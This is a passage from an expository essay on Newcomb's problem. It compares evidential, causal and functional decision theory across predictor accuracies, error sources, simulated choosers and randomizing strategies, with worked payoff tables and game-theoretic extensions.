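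An ordinary partner may not meet the higher threshold. Suppose a player considers herself typical and regards every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If she cooperates, the probability that her partner does too is 2/3, and the same holds for defection. That is easily high enough for EDT to recommend cooperation with Lewis's prizes, but too low in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. In the prison example, EDT ranks the two acts equally. EDT and CDT are therefore much less likely to disagree about an everyday Prisoner's Dilemma than one would expect from the figure of 0.5005, unless the benefits of mutual cooperation are large compared with the temptation to defect.

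Some philosophers reject the identification of the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez as arguing that the two puzzles differ significantly, and Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to his impersonal problem than to the standard Newcomb problem. But according to the blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, even Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT and doubts most supposed real-life Newcomb problems, accepts versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma as realistic ones. The post adds that neither theory's answer in these cases is obviously wrong.

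### The argument from average returns

One-boxers often defend their choice by asking two-boxers why they aren't rich. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes two versions of this argument. In one, the rational act is the one with the highest expected return. At R = 0.9, the expected return is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Wells objects that "expected return" here means the value that EDT assigns to the act, so the argument assumes its conclusion.

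The more persuasive version starts from what happens to people. Wells imagines Eva, who one-boxes every month, and Casey, who two-boxes every month. Eva becomes far richer. The best explanation, according to the argument, is that she chooses rationally and Casey doesn't. (Wells stipulates that they forget each round and always think they are choosing only once. Without this, their choices might affect later forecasts, and Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, argues that one should take one box if the problem repeats indefinitely, but both if it happens once.)

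Wells develops a reply that defenders of CDT have long given. If an observer filled the opaque box for people he judged to have blue eyes, and blue-eyed people happened to one-box while everyone else two-boxed, the one-boxers would be much richer, but only because they were given full boxes more often. Wells thinks the same explanation applies to Eva. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, she is rich because she tends to have the property that he rewards.

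The reply defeats the inference from wealth to rationality, but it doesn't refute EDT. People know the color of their own eyes, so, as Wells notes, EDT recommends two boxes in the eye-color case. But a chooser in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what the scan found, so EDT's defenders can still insist that her act is relevant evidence.

The formula for EDT's gain shows what R contributes to this dispute. One-boxers' average winnings exceed two-boxers' by

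(2R − 1) × M − K.

The first term comes entirely from how often each group finds a full box. The second is the $1,000 that every one-boxer leaves behind, which is the same at every accuracy. Raising R therefore increases only the difference in opportunity. Defenders of CDT already accept that difference and consider it irrelevant to the choice, so their reply is as good at R = 0.99 as at R = 0.51.

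The argument for one-boxing doesn't need a high R either, if it is about average winnings. Ahmed and Huw Price gave it for a predictor who is 95% reliable, and Neal points out that it applies equally well at 51%. But at that accuracy the difference in wealth would be hard to notice. Suppose one one-boxer and one two-boxer each play once, and the predictor's errors about them are independent. The one-boxer leaves richer only if her box is full and the two-boxer's is empty. The probability of this is R², which is 0.81 at R = 0.9 but only 0.26 at R = 0.51. One-boxers win most such comparisons only if R exceeds about 0.707. Below that, the two-boxer usually leaves richer, often by just $1,000. The one-boxer leaves richer less often, but by $999,000 each time.

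*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that treating a perfect predictor differently from a fallible one is irrational and reflects a known cognitive illusion. The calculations support this. Although no two-boxer can get the million if the predictor is perfect, raising R from 0.999 to 1 increases EDT's gain from one-boxing from $997,000 to $999,000, and CDT's gain from two-boxing stays at $1,000.

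A high R also makes followers of EDT willing to pay more to avoid information. In another of Wells's examples, the chooser can look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. If she looks, EDT tells her to take both boxes whatever she sees, so she expects $101,000 at R = 0.9. If she doesn't look, she will one-box and expect $900,000. She should therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look, which is also her expected gain from one-boxing. At R = 0.51 she should still pay up to $19,000. This seems strange, but Wells concedes that it doesn't show that CDT has better average returns, because people who pay not to look still end up richer on average than followers of CDT.

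Wells's own argument against EDT uses a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the chooser can either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast her choice and set a light. He turned the light on if the box holds the check and he forecast that she would take the box for free, and off if the box holds the invoice and he forecast that she would pay. Otherwise he tossed a coin to decide. She can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

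Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent sees that the light is on. Paying for the box would show that it holds the check, for a net gain of $3,000. Taking it for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the invoice and an expected gain of $2,667, so EDT recommends paying. If the light is off, she expects to lose $3,667 by paying and $4,000 by taking the box for free, so EDT again recommends paying. A follower of EDT who foresees this will pay the $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then take the box for free, losing $1,000 a round on average. A follower of CDT skips the fee, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 a round on average. The same fair coin determines what both of them find in the box, so luck doesn't explain the difference.

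This argument needs an accurate predictor, unlike the original dispute. At these prices, a follower of EDT who sees the light pays for the box only if R is above about 0.968. With a less accurate predictor, she looks at the light, takes the box for free and does as well as a follower of CDT. If the box cost only $1,000 and the fee were less than that, the required accuracy would fall to about 0.69.

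## Tracing where the predictor's success and its errors come from

To apply FDT, a chooser has to know why the predictor is usually right. Two predictors might each be right 80% of the time, one relying on a gene that is more common among one-boxers and the other on a somewhat unreliable simulation of the chooser's reasoning. Since R = 0.8 in both cases, EDT recommends taking one box against either predictor, and CDT recommends taking two. FDT recommends taking both boxes if the forecast came from the gene and one box if it came from the simulation.

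### Four sources of error

Sjölander writes each variable in a decision problem as a function of its causes and an "error term", which stands for everything else that affects it. One can write Newcomb's problem the same way. A trait such as a gene may influence both the chooser's decision and the forecast. The forecast determines what goes into the opaque box, and the decision determines what the chooser takes, though errors can enter at every step.

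The predictor may make errors because his statistics are weak. Suppose half the population carries the gene, and 80% of carriers one-box but only 20% of non-carriers do. A predictor who knows only who carries the gene, and predicts one-boxing for carriers and two-boxing for everyone else, will correctly predict the choices of 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. Being more careful won't improve his accuracy, because the gene provides no further information.

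A predictor's simulation of the chooser may be inexact. If it reproduces her reasoning 60% of the time and is otherwise only as accurate as a coin toss, his accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

He may also forecast correctly and then slip. Imagine a perfect forecaster whose assistant does the opposite of what he asks one time in five. The opaque box is full for 80% of one-boxers and 20% of two-boxers. Every forecast was right, but the chooser should still calculate with 0.8, because her winnings depend on what is in the box. If the forecasts and the assistant are each right 90% of the time, independently, the contents match her act with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, since two errors cancel out. (Neal's group-based predictor adds noise at a similar point on purpose, when he forecasts one-boxing for some people at random.)

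Finally, the chooser may slip. She decides on one box and absent-mindedly picks up both, or decides on both and leaves one behind. Suppose this happens to one chooser in five, half of all choosers decide each way, and the predictor foresees every decision but none of the slips. Compared with what people actually take, his forecasts are right for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But someone who is still making up her mind should ask what her decision is worth:

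Deciding on one box: $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $1,000 = $1,000,200

Deciding on both: 0.8 × $1,000 = $800

Deciding on one box is worth $999,400 more in expectation than deciding on two. Putting R = 0.8 into EDT's formula would give a difference of only $599,000, because that counts her slips as errors in predicting her decision. If she slipped half the time, the predictor's record would be no better than chance, but deciding on one box would still secure the million.

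The table compares these four cases. In each, there is a 0.8 probability that the contents of the box match what the chooser takes. In the last three rows, the predictor is assumed to forecast by running the chooser's decision procedure.

| Source of the errors | EDT's gain from one-boxing | FDT's gain from one-boxing | CDT's gain from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak statistics about a gene | $599,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
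| Inexact simulation | $599,000 | $599,000 | $1,000 |
| Slip in filling the box | $599,000 | $599,000 | $1,000 |
| Slip in carrying out the choice | $999,400 | $999,400 | $600 |

### How much simulation FDT requires

FDT gives a different answer in the first row because it counts only some correlations. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call the kind it counts "subjunctive dependence". A forecast subjunctively depends on the chooser's procedure if the forecast would have been different had the procedure's output been different. A forecast made by simulating her meets this condition, but one based on her genes doesn't.

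Many predictors might use both methods. Suppose one of them runs the chooser's procedure with probability s, and otherwise goes by a trait that doesn't depend on it. When he goes by the trait, he fills the box with probability t. A follower of FDT compares two cases:

If her procedure yields "one box", the box is full with probability s + (1 − s)t.

If it yields "both boxes", the box is full with probability (1 − s)t.

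The trait contributes the same amount to both, so it drops out of the comparison. FDT's gain from one-boxing is

s × M − K,

and FDT recommends one box when s exceeds K/M, or 0.001. The predictor could ignore her reasoning 99.8% of the time and she should still leave the thousand behind.

If he tosses a fair coin whenever he doesn't run her procedure, his accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, which equals 0.5005 when s = 0.001. EDT and FDT then have the same threshold. They separate when the trait is itself a good guide to what people do. If r is the accuracy of the trait, the predictor's overall accuracy is

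R = s + (1 − s)r,

and different combinations of s and r can produce the same R. Each row below gives R = 0.8.

| Probability that he runs her procedure (s) | Accuracy of the trait (r) | EDT's gain from one-boxing | FDT's gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | $599,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.7998 | $599,000 | $0 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | $599,000 | $199,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.667 | $599,000 | $399,000 |
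| 0.6 | 0.5 | $599,000 | $599,000 |

A follower of FDT can still learn something from R if she has an idea of how accurately traits can predict choices. Suppose she is confident that no trait could give an accuracy above 0.77, and the predictor's accuracy is 0.95. Then s must be at least (0.95 − 0.77)/(1 − 0.77), or about 0.78. A predictor's success is harder to explain by traits alone when his accuracy is closer to perfect.

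A trait can be "independent of her procedure" and still affect how she reasons. Neal describes a version of the smoking lesion problem in which the lesion influences which decision rule people use, while everyone has the same beliefs and desire to smoke. Ahmed thinks this absurd, because a realistic lesion would also have to promote smoking among people who had never heard that smoking was a sign of it. Neal replies that we can imagine that everyone has heard. In his version the lesion affects which procedure people use, but a different output from that procedure still wouldn't remove the lesion, so FDT should recommend smoking here too.

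### Are group statistics independent of the procedure?

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor can succeed without using anything that resembles the chooser's procedure. The predictor might rely on the chooser's nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or on her past behavior. He might also have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favorite color and that she will struggle not to pick it up. MacAskill argues that most possible methods are like this, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. Yet the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate FDT, and that appeal never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

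Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who commented on a draft of the essay, suggested that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing in these cases. A reply below the essay, evidently also his, distinguishes problems in which the act is only evidence about the box's contents from problems in which the contents depend on the decision procedure. FDT has to recommend one-boxing only in the second kind.

That position is consistent, but it weakens a popular argument for FDT. When R = 0.8 comes entirely from a gene, one-boxers still end up much richer on average. A follower of FDT who takes both boxes has to dismiss this difference in wealth, as defenders of CDT do in every Newcomb problem. She then needs some other argument for one-boxing against a simulator.

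The reply also questions whether nationality is independent of the procedure. Suppose the chooser is Scottish, 10% of Scots grew up with a particular fairy tale, and the tale is part of why she two-boxes. If her procedure had yielded "one box", the other Scots who grew up with the tale might have one-boxed too. The reply concedes that this connection is much weaker than a simulation, and that a change in the choices of 10% of Scots might not alter the forecast.

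But FDT's threshold is so low that a weak connection can justify one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box for Scots with a probability equal to the proportion of Scots who one-box, a shift of 10 percentage points in that proportion is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $100,000. Subtracting the forgone $1,000 leaves FDT a gain of $99,000 from one-boxing. One-boxing would break even if one Scot in a thousand shared her reasoning.

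The answer is less clear if the predictor forecasts whatever most Scots do. If the chooser knows that 30% of them one-box, the fairy-tale readers would only raise the figure to 40% by switching to one-boxing. That wouldn't change the forecast, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. If she has no idea what the figure is, their switch might create a one-boxing majority, which happens if the current figure is between 40% and 50%. If she considers every figure from 0% to 90% equally likely (it can't be higher, since the readers currently two-box), the probability of this is 1/9, and one-boxing gains about $110,000 by FDT's calculation.

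Statistics about Newcomb choices are therefore a doubtful example of an independent trait, because they partly record how other people reasoned about the same problem. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians in which a predictor somehow achieves R = 0.8. The two groups differ in diet, religion and reading, but also in the examples of deliberation they know and perhaps in their skill at logic. Even a forecast based on who eats spaghetti could depend indirectly on the reasoning of people like the chooser. The green paint is a better example of independence, since it works on her impulses whatever anyone concludes about the problem. (Neal thinks she should take both boxes in the town whichever of these links explains the forecasts, because her choice affects none of them.)

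### Schwarz on what the chooser should imagine

How many other Scots would have chosen differently depends on what a follower of FDT is supposed to imagine. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He understands the theory to say that she should imagine FDT itself recommending a different act. Everyone who has ever followed FDT would then have acted differently, including any followers whose choices are in the predictor's data.

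Schwarz thinks this leads to strange advice. In one of his examples, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable, and he believes his father followed FDT when facing the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have the child, even though he has already been born and nothing he does now can change that.

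He asks why the chooser shouldn't instead imagine that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. Such agents are possible, so she wouldn't have to imagine anything impossible. This change could reverse the verdict on forecasts based on group statistics. If she imagines a difference only in herself, the other Scots choose as before and the forecast doesn't change. But a predictor who reads her disposition from a brain scan could now count as responding to her, even if he never runs her procedure.

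Yudkowsky and Soares want her to imagine that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. Schwarz objects that nobody has a good account of how to do this. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if her procedure had yielded a different output, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million. She needs a rule for which consequences to keep. It is easy to say which ones Yudkowsky and Soares want her to keep when the predictor runs an exact copy of her procedure, but not when the predictors are the fairy-tale readers. The formula s × M − K doesn't help in that case, because the dispute is about the value of s.

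MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators run the same procedure if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different procedures if it means "negative". MacAskill thinks that the choice between these interpretations is arbitrary, and that it is therefore arbitrary whether a predictor has run the chooser's procedure.

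The reply below his essay concedes that this is a big challenge, but argues that other theories have similar gaps. CDT takes the causal structure of a problem as given and doesn't explain how to discover it. And anyone who thinks that suffering depends on which computation a brain performs already needs facts about which computations physical things perform. These comparisons make the problem less damaging to FDT, but they don't provide the missing account. Scientists have well-tested ways of finding out what causes what, and the reply acknowledges that a method for learning causal structure may seem more plausible than one for learning what FDT needs.

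Noise also makes it harder to defend FDT by appealing to what people ordinarily mean by "if she took one box". Suppose the opaque box is empty and the predictor has sometimes been wrong. Schwarz says it is natural to answer that the chooser would get nothing if she took only that box. He allows that "a million" can also be a natural answer if the predictor is highly reliable, because one may then reason back from her act to what the predictor must have forecast. That reading becomes less natural as the predictor becomes less reliable, yet FDT favors one-boxing even at s = 0.01, so its defenders can't rely on the ordinary meaning. Schwarz advises them to drop claims that depend on it and to talk only about what would be so if the procedure's output were different.

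### Does FDT's verdict jump?

MacAskill also objects that tiny changes in how the predictor works can reverse FDT's recommendation. He first imagines a physical condition, like the lesion, that causes people to one-box and also causes money to appear in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then imagines that the condition produces the money through another agent, who looks for the condition, sees that it will make someone one-box, and fills her box. MacAskill presumes that FDT's supporters would switch to one-boxing, and he finds it arbitrary that an intermediary should matter so much.

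An agent who only checks for a lesion hasn't run the chooser's decision procedure, so s is still 0 and FDT still recommends taking both boxes. Adding a person to the causal chain changes the recommendation only if that person models the chooser's reasoning.

MacAskill's second version is harder to answer. It starts with the same physical condition and makes it slightly more complicated and agent-like at each step, until it becomes a predictor who thinks through the chooser's problem as she would. At some step FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he finds it very implausible that such a small physical difference could determine what she ought to do.

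The reply is that this is like any other case in which one option overtakes another. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a very small change can reverse the recommendation of any theory that maximizes expected utility. CDT has such thresholds too. Let c be the probability that somebody will fill the opaque box only after watching the chooser, and suppose its contents are otherwise already fixed. Under CDT, the gain from one-boxing is c × M − K, so the recommendation changes at c = 0.001, just as FDT's changes at s = 0.001.

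The comparison works if dependence comes in degrees, or if the chooser is unsure whether it is present. FDT's gain from one-boxing then rises smoothly from −$1,000 through zero, and her choice hardly matters near the threshold. But suppose each condition in MacAskill's sequence either counts as running her procedure or doesn't, and she knows which. At the first condition that counts, the gain could jump from −$1,000 to $599,000, even though R is 0.8 before and after. A threshold alone doesn't explain such a jump in how much the choice matters. To avoid it, FDT's supporters need an account of partial dependence, which raises Schwarz's question again.

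### When the chooser may be the simulation

CDT can also recommend one-boxing if the predictor uses a simulation. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts in detail, which is far beyond present technology. On a functionalist view, having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so such a simulation would be conscious and its experience would be just like the chooser's. Someone deliberating about the boxes therefore couldn't tell whether she was the real chooser or the simulation. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled the opaque box yet, and her choice will determine what goes into it.

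Neal acknowledges that this might seem to break the rules of Newcomb's problem, but argues that if it is allowed, both CDT and EDT recommend taking one box. The size of the gain depends on assuming that the chooser thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser, and that she cares about the real chooser's winnings even if she is the simulation.

A follower of CDT reasons that if she is the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 into the real chooser's box. If she is the real chooser, one-boxing costs her $1,000. Her expected gain is

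0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

EDT also takes into account that the simulation and the real chooser will probably do the same thing. Let R be the probability that they do. If she is the simulation and one-boxes, the real chooser gets the million, and also gets the thousand if she chooses differently, for an expected total of M + (1 − R)K. If the simulation two-boxes, the real chooser's box is empty and she expects RK. The difference is M − (2R − 1)K. If she is the real chooser, the difference is the usual (2R − 1)M − K. The average of the two is

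R × (M − K) = $999,000 × R.

With R = 0.8, the results are as follows:

| | If she is the simulation | If she is the real chooser | Expected gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 | $499,500 |
| EDT | $999,400 | $599,000 | $799,200 |

CDT's figure is the same at every R because the simulation's choice fixes the forecast whether or not the real chooser goes on to agree. Even at R = 0.5 both theories favor one-boxing by $499,500. Slips in filling the box do reduce CDT's gain. If an assistant reverses one forecast in ten, the simulation's choice changes the real chooser's chance of a full box by only 0.8, and the gain falls to $399,500. (If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, Neal finds that the chooser may do best to randomize.)

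The odds don't have to be even. Suppose the predictor simulates only a fraction s of choosers, and that someone deliberating regards herself as equally likely to be any of the simulated or real people. The odds that she is a simulation are then s to 1, and CDT recommends one-boxing when

s × M > K.

This is also FDT's condition, so both theories start to recommend one-boxing at s = 0.001, although a follower of CDT reaches that recommendation by considering only what her choice might cause.

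Whether a simulated chooser cares about the real one matters more. A comment below MacAskill's essay describes someone who cares only about what happens to herself. If she is a simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she has chosen, so nothing she does can benefit her. If she is real, CDT favors two-boxing by $1,000. Since she has an even chance of being real, the average advantage is $500. EDT still recommends one-boxing to her if R exceeds 0.5005, as in the ordinary problem.

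The argument also requires the simulation to be conscious. Another comment suggests that a predictor might forecast accurately without explicitly simulating anyone, and mentions a possible reply, that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must be conscious. If that reply is wrong, a predictor could reproduce the chooser's reasoning step by step in a model that has no experiences. She could then infer that she was the real chooser from the fact that she had experiences. CDT would again recommend taking two boxes, while FDT would recommend taking one, since it requires only that the model's output depend on the same procedure as her choice does.

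## Working out how the predictor treats a chooser who randomizes

A chooser who can't decide between one box and two might consider flipping a coin. Whether that is a good idea depends on what the predictor does when he foresees a coin flip, which the usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify. If he can't tell how the coin will land, he will be right about half of all coin-flippers whatever he forecasts. He is supposed to fill the opaque box for people he expects to one-box, so he has no rule for someone equally likely to do either.

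What is missing is a fill rule, g(p), the probability that he fills the opaque box for a chooser who one-boxes with probability p. Given that rule, her expected winnings are

M × g(p) + K × (1 − p).

Raising p slightly costs her K times the increase, because she takes the transparent box less often, and gains her M times whatever the increase adds to g(p). If the best p lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the rule is smooth there, the two must balance:

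M × g′(p) = K,

where g′(p) is the slope of the fill rule. With the usual prizes the slope has to be 0.001, which is almost flat. A rule with that slope all the way from p = 0 to p = 1 would give one-boxers a chance of a full box only a tenth of a percentage point higher than two-boxers.

A randomizer collects K × (1 − p) on average from the transparent box, so she does better than a plain one-boxer only if her chance of a full box falls short of the one-boxer's by less than (K/M) × (1 − p). At p = 0.9 the shortfall has to be under 0.0001, so the predictor would have to treat someone who takes both boxes a tenth of the time almost exactly like someone who never does.

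### What different fill rules pay

Nozick's rule leaves the box empty for anyone who consciously randomizes, for instance by taking one box if the next object she sees is blue. If she takes one box with probability p, she expects K × (1 − p), which is less than the K she would get by simply taking both. Neal compares the rule to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. The rule also awkwardly leaves the box empty for someone who deliberately one-boxes with probability 0.9999 but doesn't cover someone who merely wavers and is just as unpredictable.

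In a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that the predictor fill the box with the same probability p, so that g(p) = p. Her expected winnings are then

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

which rise by $9,990 for every percentage point added to p, so p = 1 is best. A reader objected that a coin would defeat the predictor, since he could no longer be right every time. Aaronson agreed that he couldn't, but answered that he doesn't need to be. The coin-flipper expects $500,500, about half of what she would get by one-boxing, and the original puzzle is back. Aaronson gave a similar answer to the suggestion that quantum randomness makes people unpredictable: the predictor only has to know the probabilities.

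Aaronson's rule is a straight line, and no straight line makes randomizing the uniquely best policy. Suppose the predictor's accuracies R1 and R2 are the same for choosers with every p. Then

g(p) = R1 × p + (1 − R2) × (1 − p),

and her winnings change at a constant rate as p rises, so an extreme is always at least as good as anything in between. This is why Fearful, in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, ends up at p = 1 against an accurate predictor. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports the same pattern for a program that chooses p: the best policy is to one-box above an accuracy of 0.55 and to two-box below it. (The formula for the threshold gives 0.55 when the large prize is ten times the small one.)

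But holding R1 and R2 fixed is a stronger assumption than it looks, because a predictor who is right about 90% of coin-flippers must have some way of telling how their coins will land. If he knows only p, his forecast is independent of the draw, so R1 + R2 = 1 for each such chooser.

Now suppose he fills the box whenever one-boxing is likelier than not. Neal mentions a way of scoring predictions that suits this rule: if people can observe p, a forecast of one-boxing counts as correct when p is at least one half, and a forecast of two-boxing when p is at most one half. By that standard the predictor can be perfect without foreseeing a single coin. A chooser with p = 0.51 is sure of the million and expects another $490. The closer she gets to one half, the closer her winnings get to $1,000,500. (If he leaves the box empty at exactly one half, she has no best p, because she could always have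 gone a little lower.)

Small errors in his estimate of p can wipe out this bonus. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. At p = 0.51 he puts her below one half 42% of the time, and she expects about $580,000. Her best p is about 0.71, where he almost never puts her below one half and she expects $277 more than from plain one-boxing.

| Fill rule | p = 1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.51 | p = 0 | Best p |
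|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick: empty for anyone who randomizes | $1,000,000 | $100 | $490 | $1,000 | 1 |
| Aaronson: full with probability p | $1,000,000 | $900,100 | $510,490 | $1,000 | 1 |
| Full if one-boxing is likelier | $1,000,000 | $1,000,100 | $1,000,490 | $1,000 | Just above 0.5 |
| Full if one-boxing seems likelier, with errors in estimating p | $1,000,000 | $1,000,100 | $579,750 | $1,000 | 0.71 |

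All four rules agree on how to treat committed one-boxers and committed two-boxers, so a chooser can't use the predictor's record with people who don't randomize to work out which rule the predictor follows.

### A predictor who takes a majority vote

Neal derives a fill rule from a method of prediction. The predictor can't measure a chooser's brain perfectly, so he adds some randomness to his simulation of her to represent what he doesn't know. Because a single run might mislead him, he runs three and fills the box if at least two of the simulated choosers take one box. Neal sets aside differences caused by distraction and the like, and assumes that the real chooser and the three simulated ones deliberately and independently randomize with the same probability p.

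At least two of three take one box with probability

g(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The slope of this is 6p(1 − p), so the condition for the best p becomes

6,000,000 × p(1 − p) = 1,000.

One solution is p = 0.99983. The other, p = 0.00017, is the worst possible policy and pays eight cents less than always taking both boxes.

At p = 0.99983 the chooser takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which gains her 17 cents on average. She loses the million only if two of the three simulations take both boxes, which is so unlikely that it costs her only about eight cents on average. She therefore comes out about eight cents ahead of a plain one-boxer. Neal admits that this may seem underwhelming, but it is enough for his purpose. She gains because her draw and those of her simulations are independent. If they all had to make the same choice, as some arguments for one-boxing seem to assume, she would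 get the million with probability p and the thousand otherwise, and randomizing could only hurt her.

More simulations make the gain larger. With eleven, the predictor fills the box if six or more take one box, and the slope of the fill rule is 2,772 × (p(1 − p))⁵. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives p(1 − p) = 0.05146 and p = 0.946. On average, the chooser then collects $54.42 from the transparent box and loses $9.45 from the chance that six or more simulations take both boxes, for a net gain of about $45.

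| Simulations | Best p | Gain over always one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0 |
| 3 | 0.99983 | $0.08 |
| 5 | 0.994 | $3.87 |
| 11 | 0.946 | $45 |
| 101 | 0.703 | $287 |

A single simulation gives Aaronson's rule. As the number of simulations grows, the majority becomes a better guide to whether p is above one half, and the rule approaches the one that pays nearly $1,000,500. More simulations help the randomizer because they improve the predictor's estimate of p without giving him any information about her actual draw. But against eleven simulations, p = 0.9 still leaves her $196 worse off on average than plain one-boxing, because the chance of a wrong majority rises steeply as p falls.

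### Judging the policy and judging the act

So far the calculation has compared policies, as if the chooser could commit to a value of p. One reader of Aaronson's post described the chooser as free to pick which program to run, possibly one with random steps, but required to hand it to the predictor and live with the result. If the chooser hands over the program before the forecast and can't change it afterwards, all three decision theories recommend the p that maximizes M × g(p) + K × (1 − p). CDT recommends it too because the choice of p then causes the forecast.

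In the standard problem, the chooser acts after the forecast. If she follows CDT, she therefore reasons that each percentage point added to p costs her $10 from the transparent box and gains her nothing, so she sets p = 0. Neal points out that under Aaronson's rule EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so the two theories still disagree when randomization is allowed in this form.

EDT's recommendation depends on whether the chooser evaluates her policy or her act. Adopting a policy is evidence about what the predictor found when he examined her, so if she is choosing between policies, she picks the best p for the fill rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is likelier, she might settle on p = 0.51. But she is then in the same position as Neal's randomizers who know their own odds, and if her device comes up "one box", under EDT she should ignore it and take both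 boxes.

The same thing happens under any fill rule g if the predictor knows only p. Once the chooser also knows p, the box is full with probability g(p) whichever act she performs.

This makes the $1,000,490 hard to collect, since a good predictor will foresee that she will override the device. She needs a machine that takes the boxes for her, or some other way to make sure she obeys the draw. Someone who settles on p = 1 is less likely to talk herself out of it, since taking both boxes would be evidence that her p had never been 1.

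The chooser's act would also be linked to the forecast again if she didn't know her own odds. Suppose the predictor follows Aaronson's rule and she regards every value of her own p as equally likely. If she one-boxes, her p was probably high, and the box is full with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 if she two-boxes. EDT then favors one-boxing by about $332,000.

Because of cases like these, Neal considers relaxing one of his conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. The original condition is that R remains the chance of a correct forecast given each act, whatever else the chooser knows. A randomizer who knows her p can't satisfy it. The weaker condition requires only that R remain her overall chance of being correctly predicted, before she knows the outcome of her randomizing device.

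A follower of FDT doesn't override the device if the forecast comes from a model of her decision procedure. If her procedure output "Toss the coin, then take both boxes anyway", the predictor's model would output it too. She therefore compares whole policies, including what she will do after each result, and sticks to the best one.

In the majority-vote case, a follower of EDT or CDT can obey the draw without any machine, because she may be one of the simulations. With three simulations and one real chooser, Neal gives her a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs her $1,000. There is a 3/4 chance that she is a simulation, and then her choice matters only if the other two simulations split, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Her expected gain from one-boxing is

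−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000,

assuming that she wants the real chooser to have the money. This is zero at p = 0.99983, the same value that maximizes the real chooser's winnings. At that point she is indifferent between the acts and has no reason to regret either result. Neal adds that the policy is stable. If she considered a slightly higher p, two-boxing would look better and pull her back down, and a slightly lower p would make one-boxing look better.

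But p = 0 is stable as well. If she is convinced that all the other versions of her take both boxes, a single vote for one box can't change the majority. One-boxing then has an expected cost of $250 and no benefit, so she takes both too, and the real chooser gets $1,000. She will one-box only if she thinks the others one-box with a probability above the lower solution of the equation. That probability is about 1 in 6,000 with three simulations, 5.4% with eleven and 30% with 101. CDT therefore permits the good policy but doesn't guarantee it. A follower of EDT who treats her choice of p as evidence about everyone else's p chooses the better solution.

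### Learning the odds without learning the draw

The fill rules above are stipulations. If the predictor has payoffs of his own, his response to a randomizer will depend on them. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues analyze such games in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024). Bob sends a robot to act for him, and Alice can pay to simulate it before dealing with it. In one version she learns exactly what the robot will do, and in the other she learns only the probabilities of its choices.

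Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difference. If Bob's robot plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice gains nothing by learning its odds but can win every time if she learns its move. Bob could instead pick at random among three robots, each of which always plays the same move. Both kinds of simulation would then reveal the move, because Bob made his random choice before Alice inspected the robot. Similarly, a Newcomb chooser who tosses her coin before the predictor examines her, and means to abide by the result, is already a one-boxer or a two-boxer when he does.

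The paper's main example is a trust game. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000 or walk away. If she lends and the robot cooperates, she and Bob each make $20,000. If it defects, it keeps her $100,000. When Alice can't simulate the robot, defecting is always better for Bob, so she walks away and both get nothing. Kovařík and colleagues describe earlier work showing that both do better if Alice can pay a small cost to simulate the robot and learn its actual move. She then sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts blindly, and Bob sometimes sends a robot that cooperates and sometimes one that defects.

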